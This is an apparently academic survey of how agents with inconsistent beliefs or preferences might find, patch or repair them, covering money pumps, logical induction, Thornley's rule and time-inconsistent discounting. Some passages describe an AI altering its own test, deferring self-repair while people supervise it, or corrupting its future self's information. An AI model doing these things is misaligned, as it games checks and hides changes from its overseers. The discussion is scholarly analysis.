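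The proof uses the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Timetabling exams can pose the same problem. Suppose a school has three exam sessions, and some pairs of exams have a student in common. A teacher who hasn't seen the timetable gives every exam a one-third chance of being in each session. The teacher is also certain that no exam occupies two sessions and that no student has two exams at once. These opinions are consistent only if a timetable without clashes exists. If one exists, the teacher can rotate its sessions to get two more and give each of the three a one-third chance, which produces the original figures. With several hundred exams, the teacher may have no practical way of finding out whether the opinions are consistent, even though each one seems reasonable on its own.

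It is easier to confirm that opinions are consistent than to confirm that they aren't. If an agent's opinions about m statements are consistent, a list of at most m + 1 scenarios, with a probability for each, is enough to prove it. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works for every inconsistent set. Someone could show the agent a set of bets that it would accept and that would lose money in every scenario, but to confirm that they always lose, the agent would have to find the scenario in which they pay best, and that problem is NP-complete too. So an agent may be unable to verify that its opinions are inconsistent even when it is told exactly what is wrong with them.

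Some arrangements of beliefs are much easier to check. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a method for cases where each statement links at most two facts and the links never form a loop. Its running time grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of facts, so doubling the number of facts multiplies the time by about 64, which is far less than the growth in the number of scenarios.

Researchers usually expected the worst cases to take exponential time because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The refutation makes little difference to an agent checking itself. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible and implies almost the same running times. The new algorithms are also useless at any realistic size. Majdoddin (*Lowered crossover points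 of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, 2026) calculates that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat existing methods on the standard version of the problem until it has about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Agents may still be able to find their inconsistencies. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and computers often solve large practical examples of NP-complete problems quickly. An agent also doesn't need proof that it is completely coherent, as long as it finds the conflicts that harm it most. The result does undermine Omohundro's picture of an agent that considers all its possible weaknesses. But other agents have limited computing time too, and they can't deliberately exploit an inconsistency that they can't find.

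### Logical induction

Perhaps, then, an agent should aim to have no inconsistencies that anyone could find in a reasonable time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a precise standard for beliefs about mathematics and computer programs.

Complete coherence is too much to ask of beliefs about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the basic truths of arithmetic. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as confident of a claim's consequences as of the claim itself. So a fully coherent agent has to be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before it has calculated anything. Real agents have to work such things out, and they need a reasonable way to be uncertain until they do.

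Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives a sentence a 70% chance must buy and sell that sentence's shares at 70 cents. Each day, a slow and reliable process, such as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs, adds to a list of established theorems. Traders use the prices to decide what to buy and sell.

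A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader has only spent money. After that, every share it has bought is worth $1, and it gains another 50 cents each day. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader can exploit the agent if the trader works out its strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the time it spends on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

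Traders can profit from an inconsistency without knowing which sentences are true. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 45 cents, a trader can buy the first and sell the second without understanding either. If one sentence costs 20 cents, another costs 30 cents, and the list establishes that at least one of them is true, a trader can spend $5 on ten shares of each, which together must be worth at least $10.

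Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day, it adds more traders from a list of all possible efficient traders. It gives each a limited budget and combines them into one trader, in which later additions have less influence. It then finds prices at which this combined trader would make almost no money, and the agent adopts those prices as its beliefs for the day.

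The agent works out how a trader could take its money and changes its prices before that happens, so no actual trader is necessary. This is a good model of Omohundro's expectation that AI systems would find weaknesses that no competitor was exploiting yet.

With this approach, an agent can notice some kinds of inconsistency well before it knows the underlying facts. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 for any input number. The agent may be unable to run the program on large numbers, but it will eventually learn to give the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to nearly 1, even while it remains quite unsure which output is correct.

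#### Why the guarantee says little about speed

The agent's beliefs become fully coherent only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an agent that meets the criterion would still meet it if you set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day. The same is true if you do this on every one of the first million days.

The criterion also permits any finite loss. A trader could take a million dollars from the agent early on, and this wouldn't count as exploitation as long as the trader's winnings eventually stopped. That makes sense for an imaginary agent that can always pay, but a real agent with a million dollars would go bankrupt before it could benefit from becoming coherent.

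Nobody can calculate a general deadline either. Suppose someone could work out, for any provable sentence and any price below $1, a day after which the agent's price would always be higher. They could then find out whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. Eventually they would either find a proof or see the price miss a deadline, which would show that the sentence wasn't provable. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every sentence. An agent could still correct many particular beliefs quickly.

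Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and intend the algorithm as a theoretical ideal. It also has no way to prioritize questions, so an agent about to stake most of its resources on one plan can't direct it to check the beliefs that matter for that plan first. This may be the most serious limitation for an agent that has to repair itself before incoherence stops it, because inconsistencies in those beliefs do the most harm when found late.

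The criterion applies only to beliefs, so the pizza agent could have accurate beliefs about every theorem in arithmetic and still pay a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple. A similar method might work for preferences, with imaginary sellers in place of traders, but the agent would have to treat the sellers' profits as a reason to change its preferences.

### Flaws that losses do not reveal

An agent that never searches for its inconsistencies can still notice that it is losing money. Frequent, small losses work quite well as a warning. The pizza agent that loses a cent a day, for example, has plenty of time to check its accounts. Someone else may also point out the inconsistency, as experimenters have done with people. But some inconsistencies cost the agent nothing until an unusual situation arises.

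In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) hypothesises that even a superintelligent system could be highly successful at pursuing its goals and still make obviously bad decisions in certain rare situations. This challenges the common assumption that humans could never reliably outsmart such a system because it would recognise any bad choice that they could. The weaknesses Casper describes persist over time and do little or no harm to the system's performance in the situations it normally meets. They include decision-making faults other than incoherent preferences, but an inconsistency that only shows up in rare choices would fit the description.

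Suppose that a flaw affects one situation in a million, and that the agent deals with 1,000 situations a day. On average, it will take almost three years to meet an affected situation. An agent with this flaw has about a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 situations without trouble, so a clean record of that length is very weak evidence that the flaw is absent. If the first bad decision is ruinous, the agent will have had no warning.

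Omohundro's bird had a weakness of this kind, which did no harm until somebody parked a shiny car in its territory. He thought AI systems would do better because they could examine themselves and find such a weakness before anything exposed it. Casper's hypothesis is that a highly intelligent system can still have lasting weaknesses. Casper says it would be false if people could rarely or never build systems at or above the human level that had them. This doesn't refute Omohundro, because it leaves open how common such weaknesses would be in a system that was actively looking for its own faults. Because Casper defines these weaknesses as stable, one that the system found and removed wouldn't count.

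### Limits that self-improvement may not cross

An agent might look for a flaw in the right place and still not recognise it, because it has to judge its reasoning with that same reasoning. A fault in its standards may look fine when judged by those standards.

Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, considers whether AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. He begins with a program that learns to classify examples and is scored on its accuracy. Some examples are ambiguous, so the program can't get a perfect score by predicting better, but it could by altering the test so that every example belonged to the same class. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the opportunity. One could call this ignorance of the strategy, indifference to it, or a failure of rationality. If greater capability always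 brought greater rationality, a sufficiently powerful version of the program would start altering the test.

Krueger thinks imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but he suspects there may be limits that self-improvement won't cross. He compares this to counting. Adding 1 to a whole number always gives another whole number, so you never reach ω, the first infinite ordinal number. You can get to ω + 1 by adding 1 only if you start at ω. Similarly, an agent may need to have a certain kind of rationality already before it can see any reason to acquire it.

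Krueger offers this as an analogy. Adding 1 is always the same operation, whereas an agent can change in many ways, some of them by accident. He acknowledges that random changes and competition might push AI systems across boundaries they would never cross deliberately, and that rationality probably isn't a single scale. Still, the conjecture describes a real possibility that the early-repair argument leaves out. An agent could make every improvement it was able to recognise and stop there, with a serious inconsistency left over.

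#### The agent that thinks 51 is prime

A commenter called dxu replied to Krueger by describing an agent that is perfectly rational except that it is certain that 51 is prime (in fact, 51 = 3 × 17). The agent began by assigning this belief a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower. If it divides 51 by 3 and gets 17, it will presumably conclude that it made an arithmetic mistake. It won't find anything wrong with itself, however long it looks.

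But dxu argued that if this agent builds a successor, the successor won't have the flaw. The agent doesn't particularly want its successor to believe that 51 is prime. Even if it did, it would see no need to build the belief in, because it thinks any intelligent system could work out that 51 is prime. So it would leave the successor to do its own arithmetic, and the successor would find that 51 isn't prime.

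This is a good counterexample to the idea that an agent can remove only the flaws it notices. The original agent never notices its mistake, but the mistake disappears anyway. If most flaws were like this, slow detection wouldn't matter much.

It works only under fairly special conditions. The agent has to design its successor's beliefs afresh, since a copy of itself would inherit the certainty about 51. It also has to leave the new system alone. If it tests the system on a few easy questions and gets the answer that 51 is divisible by 3, it will think the design has failed and probably change it. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to study every change with great care, and here that care would preserve the flaw.

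The agent also has to survive long enough to build a successor. Because it is certain that 51 is prime, it would bet everything it owns on this to win one cent. If anyone offers it that bet before it builds the successor, it will lose the resources it needs to build one.

Inconsistent preferences are less likely than false beliefs to disappear in this way. A successor can use arithmetic to check a belief about 51, but it can't find out from the world whether it should prefer onion to mushroom. If the pizza agent builds an assistant to order its lunch, it would naturally give the assistant its own three preferences, and the assistant would then pay for the same swaps. The agent might notice the circle while writing the preferences down, but then it would have detected the inconsistency in the ordinary way.

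An agent may drop some preferences on purpose. In another of dxu's examples, an agent wants to make paperclips but also strongly dislikes any future in which someone prints a particular 64-character string. Another commenter explained that people are less likely to print the string if the agent doesn't have this preference, presumably because they would only bother to print it to threaten the agent. So the agent leaves the preference out of its successor. But this agent knows about the preference and sees what is wrong with having it, so the example doesn't show how an agent could fix flaws it can't see.

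All of dxu's agents are almost completely rational, with one small fault added. He pointed this out himself, and allowed that agents that don't fit the usual picture of rationality at all, such as humans, might behave differently. The fully rational part of the 51 agent alone designs a good successor. An agent with conflicts throughout its preferences may have no sound part that can do this.

Another commenter thought that self-modification would remove some kinds of irrationality and leave others, and Krueger replied that this was the point of his comparison with the ordinals. The commenter's example was an agent that only ever cares about the next hour. At noon it cares about what happens until one o'clock, and at half past twelve it cares about what happens until half past one, so its preferences are time-inconsistent. If it builds a successor at noon, it will want the successor to care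 only about the hour up to one o'clock. The successor's preferences no longer shift with the clock, which removes that inconsistency, but it is as short-sighted as the agent that built it. The commenter imagined that ages later the successor, having taken over the universe, would be putting all its resources into time travel and worrying that its clock was wrong.

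## Stopping the losses without becoming coherent

An agent that has found a conflict in its preferences may be unable or unwilling to remove it, but it can still try to stop the losses. The pizza agent, for instance, could adopt a rule that keeps it from paying to trade its way back to the pizza it started with, while still preferring onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. If such a rule prevents enough of the losses, it hardly matters how long a repair would take.

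### A rule about options already turned down

Writers on AI have often claimed that an agent can't stop its losses without becoming coherent. They cite theorems that supposedly prove that an agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless its choices fit expected utility theory. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that was better in some way it cares about and worse in none. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems people usually cite proves that incoherent agents will sometimes follow such strategies.

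Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects utilities with the four requirements on preferences, but it isn't about losses. The results about bets that lose money whatever happens concern degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem links dominated strategies to expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments link preferences to losses more directly. Thornley argues that they aren't theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses that may not hold for a real agent.

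A narrower claim can be proved. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for every swap and always trades at that price. If it would pay two cents to go from mushroom to pineapple and two cents to go from pineapple to onion, it must demand at least four cents to go back to mushroom, or a seller can profit from the round trip. This rules out circular preferences for an agent that always makes the trades it prefers, but not for an agent with a patch, which sometimes refuses them.

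Under Thornley's patch, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The patch was designed for agents with gaps in their preferences, like the job-seeker who can't rank Lisbon against Oslo. The job-seeker gives up Lisbon with an extra $100 for Oslo, and is then offered Lisbon without the $100. That is worse than the Lisbon job they turned down, so they refuse it and keep Oslo. They have lost nothing and haven't gone against any preference, since they never preferred Lisbon to Oslo.

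The rule also stops the pizza agent's losses. The agent pays one cent to swap mushroom for pineapple. When the seller then offers onion, the agent refuses, because it likes onion less than the mushroom it turned down. It has paid one cent for a swap it wanted, and its preferences are still circular. Refusing at this point is better than waiting for the last swap. If the agent took the onion and only then refused to go back to mushroom, it would have paid a cent for a slice it likes less than the one it started with.

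But the agent has turned down onion, which it likes more than pineapple. If the seller repeats the offer, the rule forbids both choices, because onion is worse than the mushroom it gave up and pineapple is worse than the onion it refused. The agent could avoid this by applying the rule only to swaps and otherwise keeping what it has.

Thornley accepts in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents* that an agent with circular preferences can escape a money pump only by choosing against a strict preference at some point, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences never has to.

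Gaps are easier to manage because an agent that plans ahead can follow the rule without acting against its preferences. Suppose the agent gives up A and then has to choose between B and C. The rule would force it to act against a preference if it preferred B to C but had to take C because B was worse than A. But if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Both remaining options would then be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept A. The proof requires that the agent knows which trades it will be offered, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences, which the pizza agent lacks.

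### What the rule needs and what it costs

The agent has to remember what it has turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the usual arguments leave out this ability, since they assume the agent judges each choice only by the options still open. A computer can easily store a list of ten million refusals, but keeping track of them is harder for an agent that acts through many copies or assistants. If one copy gives up Lisbon with the $100 and another accepts Lisbon without it, together they have lost $100 even though neither has broken the rule.

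The agent also has to recognise options when they come back in a different form. A company might turn down a factory at one price and, years later, consider a twenty-year lease on the same building with a share of the profits going to the owner. If nobody at the company works out that the lease is worse than the old offer, the rule won't stop the company from signing it.

The rule can also block good trades when circumstances change. Suppose someone can't decide between renting for $1,000 a month and buying a flat for $300,000, and turns the flat down. A month later the flat costs $310,000 and the landlord has doubled the rent, so they would now much rather buy. But the rule forbids buying, because the flat at $310,000 is worse than the same flat at $300,000, which they turned down. If they apply the rule only to swaps, they will go on paying double rent. A sensible person would drop the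 rule here, because the loss comes from the landlord and not from their own indecision. An agent that makes exceptions like this needs some way to tell real changes in circumstances from a seller's tricks.

A further drawback for an agent with circular preferences is that other people can decide what it ends up with by choosing the order of their offers. Suppose the agent has mushroom and the seller offers onion before pineapple. The agent refuses onion because it likes mushroom more. It must then refuse pineapple too, because it likes pineapple less than the onion it has just turned down. It ends up with mushroom, but it would have ended up with pineapple if the seller had offered pineapple first. This hardly matters with pizza, but if the three options were sites for a hospital, a rival who couldn't take any of the agent's money could still choose the site.

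### Planning ahead

Instead of remembering its refusals, the agent could work out where each trade leads. If it knows about all three swaps in advance, it can reason backward from the last one. It would swap onion for mushroom, so taking the onion means ending up with mushroom. It prefers pineapple to mushroom, so it will refuse the onion. It can therefore pay a cent for pineapple, which is worth a cent, and keep it, just as it did under Thornley's rule.

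*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a sequence of offers that defeats this kind of planning. The agent again starts with mushroom. The seller first offers to go away for one cent. If the agent refuses, the seller offers it onion for free, and if it refuses that, pineapple for free. The agent reasons backwards:

- At the last offer, it would take pineapple, because it prefers pineapple to mushroom.
- So refusing onion means getting pineapple. It prefers onion to pineapple, so it would take the onion.
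- So refusing to pay means getting onion. It prefers mushroom to onion, even with a cent less, so it pays.

It could have kept both the mushroom and the cent by refusing everything.

A short-sighted agent would do better. It would see no point in paying for a slice it already had, refuse the onion, and then accept the pineapple, which it prefers, for free. The planner loses its cent because it can predict what it will do later and dislikes the result. Gustafsson extends the sequence so that an agent whose preferences aren't affected by small payments pays more than $1,000,000 at the first offer.

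Gustafsson and Rabinowicz wanted to avoid a weakness in earlier money pumps aimed at planners. Those pumps worked only if the agent expected to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, and it isn't obvious that an agent should expect this. When the seller asks for the money first, the planner pays and the trading ends, so the pump doesn't depend in the same way on what the planner would do after a mistake.

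Thornley's rule works against this pump if the planner expects to follow it. By the last offer, the planner would have turned down onion, so it couldn't take pineapple, which it likes less than onion, and would keep its mushroom. Knowing that, it has no reason to accept the onion or to pay the seller to leave. But if the last offer ever comes, its plan depends on turning down a free slice of pineapple, which it prefers to mushroom.

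### Sticking to the plan

In resolute choice, an approach that Edward McClennen introduced in 1990, an agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers to do something else. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

In the simplest version, the agent acts against its preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. At the last offer, the pizza agent prefers pineapple to mushroom, all things considered. It made its plan to avoid paying a cent, but by then the seller has stopped asking for the cent, so the plan no longer gets the agent anything it wants.

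The agent might reply that it cares about keeping to its plans, or about not being a money pump. Two of the six versions give this reply, and they differ mainly in whether the concern ranks above the agent's other preferences or is one among them. Gustafsson doubts that it is rational to care about such things for their own sake. Suppose the agent has gone through the ordinary pump as far as the onion and has already spent its cent. Refusing the mushroom would leave it with a slice it likes less and wouldn't recover the cent.

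In another version, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so it now likes mushroom best. This stops the losses, but it does so by repairing the agent's preferences. Gustafsson concludes that the money-pump argument succeeds here even though the money pump itself fails, because the agent had to give up its original preferences to escape.

Adopting a plan might also make it impossible for the agent to do anything else. Gustafsson replies that people who make plans can obviously still break them. If an agent can lock itself in, it has an option that the original problem didn't include, and that option may have a price. If it costs more than a cent, the pizza agent might as well pay the seller.

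Under the remaining version, which is the mildest, an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help the pizza agent, which does prefer to depart. In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson classed Thornley's rule for gaps as a case of this version. He denied that his objection depended on poor memory. The job-seeker may remember the Lisbon offer with the extra $100, he argued, but they can no longer have it, so it gives them no reason to refuse Lisbon without the $100. He added that a wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself favour the rule, because the job-seeker could also avoid them by filling the gap. Bradley takes the other side in *Pick the sugar*, using the example of a traveller who can't compare two holidays to argue that someone can have gaps and still choose rationally over time.

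These objections matter less to whether incoherence is self-defeating than to whether it is irrational. An agent that refuses a pineapple slice keeps its money, even if refusing is irrational. Gustafsson says the argument isn't meant to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that the situations it describes are likely to arise.

They do point to a practical weakness, however. The pizza agent has to follow its rule at exactly the moments when it would prefer not to. If it asks why it should, it may find no good answer, and then the patch fails. So the patch is probably reliable only in an agent that doesn't reopen the question, or that cares about the rule for its own sake. The job-seeker is safer because, although they may have no reason to follow the rule in a particular case, they also have no preference for breaking it.

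### Whether the gaps close anyway

An agent that can tolerate gaps in its preferences might still gain by filling them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using a different pizza problem. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

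Suppose that over a year John and David expect ten chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and, on other evenings, twenty chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees to give up his veto on the first swap, and David agrees to give up his on a randomly chosen half of the second. On average, they gain ten anchovy pizzas and lose ten, so the net effect is that ten mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to a more complete set. If they are right, a patch for gaps is likely to be temporary.

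Thornley replied, in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, that the pair don't need to settle their ranking to get this benefit. If they know someone will offer them pepperoni once they have anchovy, they can take the anchovy as a step towards it. If they don't know, they won't realise they have missed anything, so nothing pushes them to change. Wentworth answered that real agents are usually in between, because they expect to trade but don't know which trades they will get. Thornley thought the pair could then treat the anchovy as a gamble and compare it with the mushroom.

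Say there is a 50% chance of the pepperoni offer. The gamble then leads either to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or to anchovy, which the pair can't rank against mushroom. Since it never leads to anything worse, one commenter thought they should always take it. That sounds reasonable, but Thornley pointed out that the same reasoning produces a circle. In terms of the two jobs:

- Oslo is better than a coin toss between Oslo with $100 less and Lisbon with $100 more. One side of the coin is worse than Oslo, and the job-seeker can't rank the other.
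- That coin toss is better than Lisbon, because one side is better and they can't rank the other.
- Lisbon is better than a toss between Lisbon with $100 less and Oslo with $100 more.
- That toss is better than Oslo.

An agent that followed this principle would exchange its harmless gaps for circular preferences, which are much worse. (The commenter disputed whether it was fair to match up the coin tosses in this way.)

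Wentworth also suspected that Thornley's rule fills the gaps by itself, since each decision adds something the agent must treat as a preference from then on. Thornley agreed that the rule moves the agent in that direction, but thought that filling the gaps might take a very long time or never happen. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal answer for a closely related rule. The agent's gaps don't close at all unless unforeseen options turn up, and even then the number of options it can't rank against one another permanently limits how far they close. An outsider may still be able to predict what the agent will do next. Once a mule that can't rank hay against water starts walking towards the hay, we know it will end up there, even though it could just as well have gone to the water.

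Thornley concedes that an agent has little reason to protect its gaps. Someone who prefers Oslo will normally resist being made to prefer Lisbon, because they would then make choices that look bad to them now. The job-seeker has no such reason to resist, because neither choice looks bad to them. So gaps might disappear by accident or through someone else's influence, even if the agent never needs to remove them. Thornley sees this as a problem, because his proposal for making AI systems willing to shut down depends on them having gaps.

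### A plan for Wednesday

Time-inconsistent preferences need a different kind of fix, because the agent has to deal with a later self that disagrees with it. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider how an artificial general intelligence might handle this. They start from discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer you have to wait for it.

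Economists usually multiply a reward's value by a fixed number δ, between 0 and 1, for each period of waiting. Suppose an agent can have either X after one period or Y after two. It now prefers X if δX > δ²Y. A period later, it prefers X if X > δY, which is the same condition, so it never changes its mind. But rationality doesn't require this formula. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, and almost every other way of discounting makes an agent time-inconsistent.

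Miller and Yampolskiy's example is an agent that multiplies a reward by 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of days it has to wait. On Tuesday it will choose between $16 that day and $30 on Wednesday.

| When the agent compares them | $16 on Tuesday | $30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |

On Monday it hopes to wait for the $30, but on Tuesday it takes the $16.

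A seller can profit from this. Suppose the agent starts with a claim to the $16. On Monday it pays $1 to exchange that for a claim to the $30, and on Tuesday it pays 50 cents to change back. It has spent $1.50 to end up with the claim it started with. Yet its ranking on each day is complete and transitive, so Miller and Yampolskiy count it as rational by economists' usual definition.

This agent also has a motive to change. An agent with inconsistent prices for apples may be indifferent to its losses, but the Monday agent prefers the $30. It can't approve of its Tuesday self's choice without already having that self's preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it would, in a sense, treat its future selves as other agents whose behaviour it wants to influence.

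#### Fixing the clock

If the agent can rewrite its preferences, the repair is simple. It changes the discount to

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1. The $16 is worth 16 × 1/2 = 8 and the $30 is worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, just as on Monday, so the agent waits. The formula works for other dates because t falls by one each day as m rises by one. A reward on a given date therefore keeps the weight it had on the day of the change.

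A late repair can remove the inconsistency and still defeat the agent's original plan. If the agent makes the change on Tuesday, m is 0 that day, the values are 16 and 15, and it takes the $16. It is now consistent, but it has made permanent the preference that on Monday it had wanted to overrule.

The repaired agent also grows more patient. Before the change, it always wanted twice as much to wait from today until tomorrow. Ninety-nine days after the change, it gives today a weight of 1/100 and tomorrow 1/101, so it will wait a day for 1% more. Its earlier self always wanted it to choose this way, because a one-day delay mattered little to that self when the delay was far in the future.

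#### Naive and sophisticated agents

An agent that doesn't change its preferences may not know that its later self will disagree. Economists call such an agent naive. A naive person plays video games today and sincerely intends to clean their room tomorrow. The next day they find it best to play again and leave the room for the day after. They may never clean it, even though every day they intend to do it the next day.

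A sophisticated person can predict this, so they might clean half the room today or promise their roommate $1,000 if the room isn't clean by tomorrow night. The promise is a form of self-binding because it makes the later self's preferred option too expensive. A less demanding alternative is to rule out plans the later self won't carry out and choose the best of those left.

In the money example, a sophisticated agent knows on Monday that it will take the $16, which is worth $8 to it that day. The $30 would be worth $10, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $2 on Monday for a reliable way to bind itself to wait. It won't pay to exchange the claims, because it knows it would later reverse the exchange. Sophistication alone prevents the $1.50 loss, but the agent needs the binding to get the $30.

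Access to a bank can also stop the losses. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent which can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will apply economists' standard discounting to money. Suppose the rate is 1% a day. On Tuesday, the agent can borrow about $29.70 against a claim to $30 on Wednesday, so it no longer has any reason to take $16 instead, although its preferences haven't changed. It may still spend the $29.70 faster than its Monday self would like. This also works only for things that people can borrow and lend, so it wouldn't have helped Ulysses with the sirens.

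Miller and Yampolskiy suggest stranger ways an AI could bind itself. It might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that self receives. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted, that their goals were mostly the same, and that its predecessor had been better at making decisions. It might then follow the old plan for fear of doing something worse. But the predecessor has to be able to say in advance what to do in every likely situation. Otherwise, it has left its plans to a less capable agent.

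#### Why an agent might wait

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not repair its preferences, at least at first. One is that the agent can avoid the need for repair by binding itself. Another is that it may be unable to change them, for instance because its creators wanted to protect goals they thought were good.

An agent may also not want to remove the conflict in its preferences, either because it dislikes changing them or because the conflict comes from goals it wants to keep. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this to someone who most wants to marry an extremely charitable person, but who dislikes how such people put strangers before their families. This person could remove the conflict by learning not to mind neglect, but might reasonably feel that this would change too much of who they are, and accept a less than ideal marriage instead.

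An AI might also put off the change for as long as people supervise it.

The fifth reason is that the agent has something more urgent to do. The expansion of the universe carries resources permanently out of reach every nanosecond, so an AI that could begin collecting them might not want to spend even a few nanoseconds fixing its preferences first. Delaying the repair makes sense only if nothing the agent does in the meantime depends on the conflict. The agent with the $16 and the $30 can safely wait until Monday night, but not until Tuesday.

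The last reason concerns the repair itself, which makes the new discount depend on how much time has passed since the change. According to the theory of relativity, less time passes for a fast-moving traveller than for someone who stays at home. Suppose an AI repairs itself and sends a copy on a very fast journey. When the copy returns, 99 days have passed at home but only one for the copy. Someone then offers each of them $100 now or $120 tomorrow. The AI at home wants only 1% more to wait a day, so it waits. The copy gives money now a weight of 1/2 and money tomorrow a weight of 1/3, so it wants 50% more and takes the $100, although the two began with identical preferences. An AI trying to escape an earlier self's plan might travel fast on purpose. This problem is remote for most agents, but it shows that a repair can depend on a measurement that a later self can manipulate.

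### Whether a patch is enough

An agent with gaps in its preferences can probably use a patch instead of repairing them. It needs a good memory and has to recognise old options in new forms, but it doesn't have to keep overruling its own preferences. It may eventually fill the gaps to get better trades, but delay does no serious harm.

Circular preferences are harder to leave unrepaired. A patch can protect the agent's money, but it leaves the agent with no settled view about which outcome to aim for, and whoever controls the order of its options can exploit that. This matters more for more ambitious agents, because large projects involve long sequences of choices and often other people who want to influence them. I therefore expect a patch to let an ambitious agent delay repairing its preferences without removing its reason to repair them.

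Self-binding also gives an agent more time to repair itself, but only from conflicts it can foresee. Ulysses's ropes worked against the sirens but would not have helped against a temptation nobody had warned him about. Changing the preference behind the conflict would have worked against both. Some kinds of binding also make later repair less likely. For example, an agent that makes its future self less intelligent so that it will stick to the plan will be worse at repairing itself later.

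## When changing oneself makes things worse

An agent that removes an inconsistency, instead of working around it, has to choose which of its preferences to change. It makes that choice with the same preferences and judgment that caused the problem. It may end up consistent but pursuing a goal it would once have rejected, or it may damage the abilities it needs for later repairs.

### Three ways to break a circle

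The pizza agent can break its circle by reversing any one of its three preferences.

| Preference it reverses | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Onion over pineapple | Pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| Pineapple over mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple |
| Mushroom over onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom |

Each repair puts a different topping first. Each also gives up exactly one preference, so the agent can't choose among them by picking the smallest change. If the options are three sites for a hospital, the choice of repair decides where the hospital goes.

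The number of equally small repairs grows quickly with the number of options. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* represents an agent's preferences as arrows between options and looks for the consistent rankings that change the fewest arrows. Across all possible graphs, the average number of equally small repairs is 2.6 with three options and 9.4 with five. In a sample of graphs with seven options, the average was 36, and fewer than 4% had a single smallest repair. Many of these graphs contain gaps as well as circular preferences, and the gaps account for some of the equally small repairs. Finding even one smallest repair is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as checking probabilities for consistency, which is NP-complete.

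The smallest repair may also be a bad one. Suppose the menu includes ham, and the agent prefers pineapple to ham, ham to mushroom, and ham to onion. Its preferences now form more than one circle, all of which include the preference for onion over pineapple. Reversing that preference breaks every circle at once, while any other repair takes at least two changes. So the smallest repair puts onion last, even if getting onion instead of pineapple is what the agent cares about most.

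A faster method gives each option a score and fits the scores to the preferences as closely as possible. It gives the original three toppings the same score, so the agent no longer minds which it gets. This avoids an arbitrary choice of which preference to reverse, but it discards all three preferences when reversing one would have been enough. It might be sensible for three hospital sites if any of them is far better than no hospital.

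### Which part of the agent wins

Circular preferences can come from a disagreement between parts of an agent, and the choice of repair then decides which part wins. Suppose a person prefers whichever job is better on at least two of pay, location and colleagues, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three smallest repairs are A, B, C, which is the ranking by pay; B, C, A, the ranking by location; and C, A, B, the ranking by colleagues. Any of these repairs leaves the person ranking these jobs by only one of the three criteria.

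Suppose the criteria belong to three departments of a company, and each department judges a repair by the option it puts first. The pay department likes its own repair best and the colleagues department's repair least. If the departments vote on two repairs at a time, the pay repair beats the location repair, the location repair beats the colleagues repair, and the colleagues repair beats the pay repair, which reproduces the company's original circle. If the company votes on two repairs and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore controls what the company wants from then on, and a department that expects to lose has a reason to block the vote.

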